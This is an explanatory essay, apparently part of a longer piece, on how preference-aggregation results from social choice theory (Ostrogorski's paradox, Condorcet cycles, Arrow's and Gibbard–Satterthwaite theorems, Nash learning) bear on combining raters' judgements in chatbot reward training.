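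Users can also influence the weights by clicking a chatbot's like and dislike buttons. Xu and colleagues describe experiments at Meta in which training a model to get likes lowered its helpfulness by 4% to 16%. The model also said goodbye up to four times as often, apparently because friendly endings attracted likes. A developer who adds likes to the reward still has to decide how much weight to give them relative to accuracy.

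A company could instead publish written principles and derive the weights from them. A principle such as "safety comes before helpfulness" ranks the criteria but doesn't set their weights. If the developers apply it literally, the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of helpfulness, and the model should refuse almost everything. Otherwise, they have to decide for themselves how large a gain in safety must be to take priority. A principle that sets a minimum standard is easier to turn into a reward, because it corresponds directly to a threshold.

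If the organisers of a public consultation asked people how important safety and helpfulness are, the replies would probably not depend on how much of either was at stake, so they could not serve as weights. Decision analysts found the same difficulty in their experiments. The organisers would do better to show people pairs of answers, one safer and one more helpful, and ask which the chatbot should give. They would still have to choose the pairs and combine the replies of people who prefer different trade-offs.

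## Does it matter whether criteria or raters are combined first?

Developers can combine several raters' views on several criteria in two orders. In the verdict-first order, each rater weighs the criteria and picks the better response overall, and the developers then combine these verdicts. In the criterion-first order, the developers combine all the raters' views on each criterion, such as accuracy or safety, and then weigh the criteria. Training one reward model on overall comparisons is verdict-first, while training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Meta did for Llama 2, is criterion-first.

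### Winning on every criterion and losing overall

The two orders can give opposite results even if all raters weigh the criteria the same way. Suppose five raters compare Responses X and Y on accuracy, tone and safety, and each prefers the response that does better on at least two of the three.

| Rater | Accuracy | Tone | Safety | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
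| 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X | X | X | Y |

X wins every criterion by three votes to two, but Y wins the vote on overall verdicts by three to two. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) gives the same pattern of votes for an election with two parties and three policy issues. Political scientists call it Ostrogorski's paradox.

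X has nine of the 15 judgements, but six of them come from Raters 4 and 5, who would each have voted for X with only two. Raters 1, 2 and 3 each give Y two judgements, just enough for a vote. Y therefore wins by three votes to two, with only six judgements. In the same way, a party can win most of the seats in a parliament with a minority of the votes.

The difference also appears in reward models. If these raters represent a large population, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the overall comparisons puts Y 0.41 points above X, while fitting separate scores for each criterion and averaging them puts X 0.41 points above Y.

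Developers who improve a response one criterion at a time can end up with a version that most raters like less than the original. Suppose they start with Y and give it X's accuracy. Raters 1, 4 and 5 prefer the new version, so it wins by three to two. The developers then give it X's tone, and after that X's safety, and each change wins by three to two. The result matches X on every criterion, but it loses to the original Y by three to two. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) notes that, when people vote on combinations of issues like this, Ostrogorski's paradox is equivalent to Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle.

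The extreme case in the table is rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* finds that it cannot happen with two issues, has a probability below 2% with three issues in a large electorate, and almost never happens with four. If five raters judged three criteria by tossing coins, the extreme case would occur 0.4% of the time. But the two orders also conflict when a response wins two criteria out of three and loses overall. With three raters judging three criteria by coin toss, the orders give different results 14% of the time. Real raters agree with each other more often than chance, so the true figure is probably lower, but the order can still matter when panels are small and votes are close.

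### When both orders give the same result

If developers only add up scores, and every rater's scores get the same weights, the order makes no difference:

sum over raters of (sum over criteria of weight × score) = sum over criteria of weight × (sum over raters of score)

If each judgement in the table counts as one point, X beats Y by nine to six whether criteria or raters are combined first. The conflict comes from taking a majority at the first step, which treats a rater who favours X on all three criteria the same as one who favours it on two.

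Majority votes can also agree if the raters' judgements follow a certain pattern. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) proves that, when all voters share the same weights, a "single-switch" pattern of opinion rules out Ostrogorski's paradox. In a simple case of this pattern, we can order the criteria so that each rater switches from one response to the other at most once. With three equally weighted criteria, each rater's overall verdict then matches their judgement on the middle one, so a response that wins on every criterion must also win overall. The raters in the table don't fit this pattern, because whichever criterion we put in the middle, one rater switches twice.

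Adding scores no longer guarantees that both orders give the same result if raters weigh the criteria differently. Suppose Farah cares mostly about safety and George mostly about helpfulness. The table shows how many points X leads by on each criterion.

| Rater | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | X's lead on helpfulness | X's lead on safety | X's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
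| Farah | 0.2 | 0.8 | +2 | −6 | −4.4 |
| George | 0.8 | 0.2 | +2 | +4 | +2.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 | −1 | −1.0 |

If we average the raters' overall leads, Y wins by 1 point. If we average the scores on each criterion first and then apply the average weights, X wins by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. The results differ because the person who cares most about safety is also the one who considers X dangerous. In general, the difference is the covariance between raters' weights and their scores, summed over the criteria, so it is zero if weights and scores are uncorrelated.

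When raters have personal knowledge of what is at stake, there is a strong argument for combining each rater's scores into an overall verdict before combining raters. Someone with a severe allergy may both notice a dangerous suggestion in a recipe and care about it more than others do. Averaging each criterion across raters first loses the connection between what a rater noticed and how much they care about it.

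### The discursive dilemma

Courts face a similar choice between the two orders. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. Judge 1 believes both, Judge 2 believes only that the contract forbade the action, and Judge 3 believes only that the defendant did it. A majority accepts each condition, but only Judge 1 considers the defendant liable.

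The defendant is liable if the court votes on the conditions and derives the verdict from the results, but not if it votes directly on the verdict. This is called the discursive dilemma. It could also arise if three raters judged whether a response was accurate, whether it was safe, and whether it was fit to send, under a rule that a response is fit only if it is both accurate and safe.

Pigozzi (2005) explains in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* that the court's majorities contradict the law, whereas the majorities in Ostrogorski's paradox contradict each other only because the result depends on the level at which people vote. She still argues that the two problems share a structure and that the same procedure should deal with both.

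Grandi makes the shared structure precise by treating the overall verdict as one more question. If an odd number of voters all obey a rule linking the questions, their majority verdicts are guaranteed to obey it exactly when the rule can be broken down into conditions on at most two questions each. For example, "an unsafe response is not fit to send" links two questions. A panel could break it only if one majority called the response unsafe and another called it fit. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would have broken the rule too. But "a response that is both accurate and safe is fit to send" links three questions, and three majorities need not share a member, so the panel can break this rule even if no member does.

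A developer can therefore let raters vote on every question separately if the only rule is that unsafe responses fail. A full definition of a good response usually links more questions, so the developer has to derive some answers from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more general theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List about procedures that settle each question using only the judgements on that question. If the questions are linked as in the court case, any such procedure that respects unanimous judgements and always gives complete and consistent answers must copy the judgements of one fixed person.

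### Raters with different trade-offs

Peer reviewers often score a paper on criteria such as novelty and soundness and also give an overall score. They may weigh the criteria differently, which the philosopher Carole Lee named commensuration bias. Whether a paper is accepted then depends partly on which reviewers it gets. Similarly, if each prompt went to a different rater, the scores of a model's responses would depend partly on which rater judged them.

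Conference organisers can try to prescribe how reviewers trade off criteria. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes how the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence did this in 2013. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, and the organisers wanted to favour exciting papers with flaws over safe, solid ones. They told reviewers to give a "strong accept" to any paper that scored 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and didn't score 1 on any. A clearly written but otherwise poor paper would have qualified, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

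Noothigattu and colleagues instead learn the trade-off from the reviews, using one mapping from criterion scores to an overall score for all reviewers. The mapping doesn't have to be a weighted sum, but a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion must not get a lower overall score. Among such mappings, they choose the one closest to the reviewers' own overall scores. They then replace each reviewer's overall score with the one the mapping gives for that reviewer's criterion scores.

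"Closest" could mean many things. They consider a family of loss functions with two settings, p and q, which determine how heavily large errors count within one reviewer's reviews and how heavily reviewers with large total errors count. To choose the settings, they consider cases where all reviewers agree on the criterion scores and differ only in their trade-offs, and require three properties:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the mapping must give it that score too.
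- Efficiency: if we sort two papers' overall scores and the first paper's are at least as high at every position, the mapping must not give it a lower score than the second.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the mapping's scores closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

Only p = q = 1 satisfies all three, which gives

loss = sum over all reviews of |reviewer's overall score − mapping's overall score|

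In these cases, the mapping gives each paper the median of its reviewers' overall scores, so an extreme report has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side of the median. Squared errors would give the mean instead. If two reviewers think a paper deserves 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5, but the first reviewer could raise it to 1 by reporting 2. With p = 2 and q = 1, a paper can even get a lower score than one with worse reviews. For example, a paper with scores of 2, 0 and 0 can get 0.25 while a paper with scores of 0, 1 and 0 gets 0.30.

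Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to IJCAI 2017, another conference on artificial intelligence. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers' overall scores differed from the mapping's by 0.47 points on average. When Noothigattu and colleagues used the mapping to select 649 papers, as many as the conference had accepted, 79.2% were the same, so about 135 accepted papers would have been rejected. They believe the new selection is better because it reflects the community's view, but there was no independent measure of quality to check this against.

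Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median can miss clear differences. If four reviewers score one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both papers get an 8. They also show that the guarantees depend on reviewers agreeing about the criterion scores. When they disagree, a reviewer can sometimes gain a lot from an arbitrarily small misreport. Raters of chatbot responses often disagree about how safe or accurate a response is, so developers who borrow the method can't rely on its protection against strategic ratings. The objection matters less if they use the mapping only to flag unusual verdicts for a second look, as the organisers of AAAI 2022 did.

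A common mapping doesn't prevent Ostrogorski's paradox either. The five raters in the first table share one, since each prefers the response that wins on more criteria.

### When weights misdescribe a trade-off

Researchers usually fit a weighted sum to learn how people weigh criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that a weighted sum can fail badly when people's judgements depend on combinations of criteria. Even models that rescale each criterion and multiply criteria together can have an error that no amount of data removes.

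The fitted weights can also misrepresent how much each criterion matters. Suppose raters give a response 1 point if it is both accurate and safe, and 0 otherwise, so both criteria matter equally. The sample contains three responses that are only accurate, one that is only safe and one that is both. The best-fitting weighted sum gives accuracy a weight of 0.14 and safety a weight of 0.43. Safety appears three times as important as accuracy only because the sample contains more responses that are accurate but unsafe than safe but inaccurate.

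Kitch and Shah's method fits a mapping that never decreases when a criterion score rises, and penalises it for departing from a weighted sum:

loss = average squared error + λ × average squared distance from a weighted sum

They choose λ by testing the fitted mappings on data not used to fit them. A large λ keeps the mapping close to a weighted sum, which is appropriate if people use weights, while a small λ lets it take other shapes if they don't. In simulations where the overall score depended on the lowest weighted criterion, a weighted sum had 1.2 times the new method's error with 50 judgements and more than 13 times its error with 1,000. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the new method removed up to 69% of the avoidable error. The improvement was small compared with the remaining variation between travellers, so a weighted sum may be good enough for predicting individual ratings.

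They also analysed reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Using a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if every reviewer had used the common mapping. They count any departure from the mapping as commensuration bias, but a reviewer who found a serious flaw that the three criteria didn't cover would also depart from it. The estimate therefore reflects both differences in how reviewers traded off the criteria and information that only the overall score contained.

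### Overall verdicts or separate judgements

In three experiments, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, compared single overall ratings of colleges or job applicants with separate ratings of each characteristic, which the researchers then combined. In the two college experiments, the combined ratings followed the four listed characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. This is weak evidence that the combined ratings were better, since a sum of ratings of four characteristics will naturally follow those characteristics.

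A more independent test used participants' own pairwise comparisons. The combined ratings matched these better than the overall ratings did with 10 colleges, but not with 60. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings. Arkes and colleagues suspected that this was because overall ratings make it easier to include appealing but illegitimate considerations, such as an applicant's charm. This fits the third experiment, where separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics.

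Raters' freedom to consider anything also makes overall verdicts valuable. A rater can penalise a condescending answer even if the developers never listed condescension as a criterion, and can decide that a small risk is acceptable in one answer but not in another. If the goal is to give people responses they prefer, the developers in the first example should choose Y, because three of the five raters prefer it and choosing X would override their trade-offs.

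With the criterion-first order, developers apply one stated trade-off to every response, whoever rated it. They can see whether raters disagree about safety or only about tone, and they can later change the weight on safety without collecting new judgements. But they have to defend that weight to people who would have chosen a different one.

The criterion-first order can also be more accurate if raters share a standard and disagree only because they make mistakes. Suppose X is better on accuracy and tone, Y is safer, and five raters independently judge each criterion correctly 70% of the time. If the developers take a majority on each criterion first, X correctly wins two or more criteria 74.5% of the time. If they take a majority of overall verdicts, X wins 71.0% of the time. This small advantage disappears if the raters disagree because they want different things, since there is then no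 correct judgement for a majority to find.

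## Can any rule be fair, and can raters game it?

When raters want different things, the majority's preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose a user asks how to start learning the piano. Response A gives a daily practice plan, Response B recommends finding a teacher, and Response C suggests some easy songs. Three raters rank them as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
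| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, Raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and Raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response loses to another by two votes to one, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. This pattern is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle.

### What a single score cannot express

A reward model gives each response one number, and numbers can't form a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, although two of the three raters prefer C to A. Any other strict ranking also contradicts at least one majority. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, because each wins half its comparisons. It predicts an even split on every pair, but the true split is two to one.

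*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why no scores can match these votes. For the model to predict that two thirds of raters choose A over B, A's score must be 0.69 points above B's. B's must also be 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's. Adding up these gaps would put A's score 2.08 points above itself.

A model that scores pairs of responses can represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a "general preference model" that gives each response a list of numbers. From two such lists it calculates a score that changes sign when the responses swap places. In a simple version, A has the numbers (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (−1, −1), and the formula is

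score of X over Y = X's first number × Y's second − X's second number × Y's first

The result is 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the model predicts that 73% of raters choose the first response in each pair. But the model no longer gives each response a single score, so developers need a different way to train the policy.

### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no votes are tied, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of responses if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. With three responses, they find that about 6% of the ways to divide raters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle.

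Cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If three raters rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. With 300 responses, there are 100 separate groups of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is over 99%. Liu, Long and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who tend to favour some responses, provided the responses' underlying appeal stays within fixed limits. Their result concerns a growing number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as concerning a growing number of raters.

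This is a limited objection to reward models. Under the theorem, a reward model fails if it contradicts the majority on even one pair of responses, and 300 responses form 44,850 pairs. The cycle may also involve only responses that the policy would rarely give. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so the cycle doesn't affect a developer who wants only the best response.

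A single inconsistent judge can also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers, tested AI judges individually and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Conflicting preferences between judges can't explain these cycles, since each judge worked alone. None of these studies measures how often panels of human raters form cycles over chatbot responses.

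Dong and colleagues argue that how a reward model represents responses also matters. A model that represents two responses identically must give them the same score, which loses information but can hide a cycle in the preferences. In tests on simulated data and on people's preferences between jokes and types of sushi, more detailed representations reduced the error from lost information but increased the error from cycles. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

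This doesn't show that developers should prefer coarser models. A detailed model that keeps all of a coarser model's distinctions can still give two responses the same score, so its best possible fit is never worse than the coarser model's. If the detailed model has a higher total error, the fitting procedure or a restriction on the scores must be partly responsible.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can produce a cycle. The Borda rule avoids cycles, but adding a third response can change which of two others ranks higher. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids all problems of this kind. Suppose that a finite number of raters, at least two, rank three or more responses, and a rule turns their rankings into a collective one. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

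- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the raters might have.
- Collective ordering: the result is a ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- Unanimity: if every rater prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each rater orders those two, not on where anyone places C.
- No dictator: there is no rater whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others think.

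*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) also presents the theorem as a description of dictatorship, the only kind of rule that satisfies both unanimity and independence.

The proof first shows that a group of raters with power over one pair of responses has power over every pair. Suppose the group can get A ranked above B even when everyone else prefers B. Let the group rank the responses A, B, C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B because of the group's power, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must also put A above C. This holds however the other raters order A and C, so by independence the group can always get A ranked above C. Similar steps extend its power to all pairs.

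The next step shows that a smaller group has the same power. Split the powerful group in two. The first part ranks the responses A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B, as in the piano example. The whole group prefers B to C, so the combined ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, it follows the first part against everyone else, because only the first part prefers A to C. If it doesn't, then it must put B above A, which only the second part prefers. One of the two parts therefore has power over a pair, and so over every pair.

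By unanimity, all the raters together have this power. Splitting the group again and again eventually leaves one rater, who is a dictator.

Developers can't avoid this problem by asking only for a winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a similar theorem holds for rules that choose a single response or a set of acceptable ones.

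### Criteria in place of voters

Arrow's proof still holds if the voters are criteria rather than people. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) lists the choice between rival scientific theories among the theorem's applications. The philosopher Samir Okasha developed this idea in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011). Thomas Kuhn had named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the criteria for judging a theory. Okasha argued that if each criterion only ranks the theories, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

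The same applies to accuracy, helpfulness and safety in a chatbot's responses. A dictator is then a criterion that always overrides the others, as safety does under a literal "safety first" rule.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles between criteria in the results of a benchmark that tested 23 language models on 57 subjects. These are the rankings of three older models on formal logic:

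| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three criteria. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But they searched for cycles, and 23 models form 1,771 possible groups of three, so this doesn't mean that a typical group forms a cycle.

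Averaging the ranks avoids cycles but violates independence. On world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, which was less accurate than every other model in the comparison. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus lost a place on speed, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of it overall. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

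Okasha's own solution was to go beyond rankings and compare how much better one theory is on one criterion with how much worse it is on another. Jacob Stegenga replied that this isn't convincing for scientific theories. Developers make the same kind of comparison when they count one point of safety as worth two points of helpfulness. They can set this exchange rate as a policy, even if there is no correct rate to discover.

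Michael Morreau objected instead to the unrestricted domain. A theory's simplicity is fixed, so simplicity can rank a given set of theories in only one way, and a rule needn't cover rankings that can't occur. He also noted that some versions of Arrow's theorem still apply when some rankings are ruled out, as long as the remaining cases are varied enough. His objection helps less with chatbots, because developers need one rule for all prompts, and the criteria can rank the responses very differently from prompt to prompt.

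### Using strength of preference

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that collecting ratings instead doesn't help if each rater has a private scale. Suppose Ana gives A a 10 and B a 2. If her scale has no fixed zero or unit, we could also write these ratings as 1 and 0, or as 500 and 499. When a rule orders A and B, independence allows it to use only her ratings of those two. If the result must also stay the same however we rescale her ratings, the rule can use only the fact that she prefers A to B, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

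Ratings do help if a point means the same for everyone. Harsanyi's theorem, on which Börgers and Choo based their case for equal range, gives a reason to add such ratings. If two gambles are equally good for each rater, developers who respect unanimous preferences must consider them equally good too, so the developers' valuation can depend only on the raters' utilities. Anyone who chooses consistently between gambles, whether rater or developer, values a 50–50 gamble at the average of its two outcomes' values. The developers' valuation must therefore be a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, plus a constant.

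The theorem does not determine the weights. In the microwave example, changing the weight on Ana's ratings reversed the result, so developers still need a reason to count one person's gain as larger than another's.

### Limiting the possible disagreements

Cycles can't arise if raters disagree in a sufficiently orderly way. Suppose they differ only in how long they want a response to be. Each has a favourite length and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. These preferences are called "single-peaked". With an odd number of raters, the middle rater's favourite response beats every other by majority vote. If three raters favour 50, 200 and 600 words, the 200-word response beats any shorter one with the votes of the second and third raters, and any longer one with the votes of the first and second.

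The piano rankings don't fit this pattern. Whichever response we put in the middle, one rater ranks it last.

Developers can check whether raters' preferences are single-peaked, but they can't change the preferences to make them so. If people differ about both length and caution, a single line may not describe their preferences, and cycles can return. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria. In 41% of them, the rankings on all 57 subjects were single-peaked. A rule that relies on single-peaked preferences would often work for benchmark criteria, but developers would need another rule for the remaining cases.

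### A weaker independence condition

Like Dhillon and Mertens, the economist Eric Maskin objects that Arrow's independence condition makes a rule ignore strength of preference. In 2025, he proposed letting the collective order of A and B also depend on how many responses each rater places between them. He proved that the Borda rule is then the only one that meets Arrow's other conditions, treats all raters and all responses equally, responds to added support, and satisfies a mild consistency requirement.

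This argument defends the rule a pooled reward model follows under ideal conditions. Near-duplicate responses weaken the argument, because they can increase the number of responses between A and B even when no one feels more strongly about A versus B.

Developers could also train the policy to sample a response at random instead of always producing a single winner. In the piano example, giving each response a third of the time would treat all three raters equally, but two users with the same question could get different advice.

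### Whether one model can suit everybody

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no voting rule can democratically align a model with everyone, so universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. The theorem shows only that every rule must break at least one condition for some set of rankings, and some violations matter much less than others. Ordinary reward training already violates independence, and people may accept this more readily than they would a dictator.

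Mishra also uses a different theorem by Sen, the liberal paradox, which concerns private matters on which only one person's preference should count. In Mishra's example, Output 1 calls a political party fascist, Output 2 denies this, and Output 3 stays neutral. One rater ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, which leads to a contradiction. But the ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and everything the raters agree on.

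Sen's paradox would arise if the second rater ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3. Individual rights would still put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, but both raters would now prefer 1 to 2, completing a cycle. The conflict depends on giving everybody the same output, so Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users. This helps if people care only about the responses they get, but not if they object to what the chatbot tells others.

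Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that results about elections need adjusting before they apply to training. Voters usually rank a short list of candidates, but the number of possible responses is unlimited and each rater sees only a few. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has seen, rather than just pick a winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues raise the related difficulty that training chooses between settings of a model's parameters rather than between separate options.

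These differences change how we should state the conditions, but they don't remove the conflict. Developers could ask a panel to rank the same three responses to one prompt, and Arrow's theorem would apply to any rule for combining those rankings. Dai and Fleisig restate several conditions to cover unseen responses and ignore very small differences. Their version of unanimity, for example, requires a clear gap in score whenever everyone in the population clearly prefers one response. Their version of Condorcet's condition uses the average strength of preference instead of counting raters. In the college example, this condition would favour mentioning the grant, although 80% of users would rather not read about it.

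### How raters can change the result by misreporting

A rule that looks fair when raters are honest may give them a reason to lie. In the diet example, three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda rule picks B. The three can make A win by claiming that B is the worst response, and the two can then respond by claiming that C is the best.

| Reports | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
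|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| The three report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| The two also report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

Both groups have acted in their own interest, since the two raters do prefer C to A. But the response with no diet plan wins, even though all five consider it worse than B. If the raters make pairwise comparisons, the three need to lie only about B and C.

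When raters choose between just two responses by majority vote, none of them can gain by lying. Raters have an incentive to lie when developers combine several comparisons into one set of scores, because a vote between responses B and C then also affects whether A beats B.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Suppose a deterministic rule uses rankings to pick one winner, and at least three responses can win. If the rule is strategyproof, meaning no rater can ever gain by misreporting, it is a dictatorship.

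Dai and Fleisig consider gaming by raters less pressing for reward models, which score a very large number of responses. They cite work on a simpler task, sorting items into two classes, in which about 10% of raters had to coordinate to change the model's output substantially. But if a chatbot learns from its users, an organised group of them could agree on how to rate answers about a topic they care about.

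### Training that discourages lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the final policy. It assumes that each rater values a response by a weighted sum of its features. One example has two raters and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail and Rater 2 only about warmth.

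| Response | Detail | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if Rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, A wins and Rater 1 gets a value of 0.5. If Rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail, B wins and he gets 0.75. A second example in the paper shows that training for the worst-off rater doesn't prevent this kind of lie either.

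A single rater can do much more damage. Suppose one rater values Response B at 0.01 and Response A at nothing, while the other raters together value A at 1 and B at nothing. If B has a feature that nobody cares about, such as many emojis, that rater can make B win by claiming to love emojis. The total value then falls from 1 to 0.01.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method (one that no rater can game) can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average. Suppose one of five raters is a dictator who values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which is worth 1 in total, although B is worth 4.99. Choosing at random doesn't remove this worst-case limit.

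They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons, and calculate a range of plausible weights for each rater.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights instead of the average.
3. Consider every median that these ranges allow, and choose the policy whose worst-case score is highest.

As in Noothigattu and colleagues' method for peer review, the median keeps raters from gaining by exaggerating. If three raters give warmth weights of 2, 1 and −1, the median is 1. The third rater could change it only by reporting a weight above 1, which would push the policy further towards the warmth they dislike.

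This argument requires that the policy can adjust every feature independently. It can then make responses as warm as possible if the median weight on warmth is positive, or as cold as possible if it is negative, without affecting any other feature. The guarantee doesn't hold without this independence, and real features often conflict. For example, adding medical detail usually makes an answer longer.

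Even with it, raters keep a small incentive to lie, because developers have to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying falls with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so halving it takes four times as many. Part of the bound on lost value also grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. The paper's results are theoretical, so they don't show how well the method would work with real raters.

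Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the policy approaches the best achievable average as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. Their proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more raters join, which is true if opinions are spread evenly around the average but not if they are lopsided. In the college example, mentioning the grant brings an average gain but a median loss, so the method would leave out the grant no matter how many users took part.

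## Should disagreement be kept instead of averaged away?

Most of the methods described so far give each response one score and train the policy towards the highest-scoring response. Developers can instead train one policy to vary among several responses, or train several policies that answer differently.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because no response needs a score of its own, the model can represent a majority cycle. Developers then look for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

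choose the policy that maximises the lowest value, over all rival policies, of P(its response is preferred to the rival's response)

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to have its outputs preferred over the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching policies. Because the game treats both players alike, the equilibrium policy is preferred to any other policy at least half the time.

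For a single prompt, this solution is a voting rule from the 1960s called the maximal lottery. A lottery here is a list of responses with a probability for each. In the piano example, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two votes to one, the maximal lottery gives each response a third of the time. Against a rival that always gives A, it wins

⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = ½

The three terms cover the cases where the policy answers with A, B and C, and A against itself counts as a tie. The result is the same against a rival that always gives B or always gives C. Every other mixture loses more than half its comparisons to some rival. For example, if the policy gave A half the time and B and C a quarter each, a rival that always gave C would win 54% of the comparisons.

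If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the diet example, it picks the crash diet, which three of five raters prefer to each alternative. Leaving Response C out of the data doesn't change this, whereas it reversed the order of A and B in the pooled reward model. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't matter either, but Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that adding near-copies can, however similar they are. Raters who have to choose between two almost identical responses may all pick the same one, which then counts as a unanimous win.

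Nash learning also has a distortion of about half of β, the lowest possible with one comparison per user. Gölz and colleagues prove that this still holds when developers penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, provided that the benchmark is the best policy that is no further from that model. In their example where standard reward learning moved the policy from A to the much worse B, Nash learning moves it towards A because it uses the direct comparison between the two, which A wins.

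### Tests of Nash learning

Munos and colleagues train such a policy by having it and an opponent each write a response. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the policy's response is better.

Munos and colleagues tested twelve variants of their method on summarising texts, with PaLM 2, a large language model from Google, as the judge. All twelve beat the starting model at least 94% of the time. Against a model trained with ordinary RLHF, five of the twelve won more than half of the comparisons. The best won 59.8%, and the worst, which had trained only against the starting model, won 14.8%. The researchers say the experiment was meant to show that the method can be used in practice, not that it is superior. Because the judge was a single language model, the experiment also can't show whether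 the method serves people who disagree.

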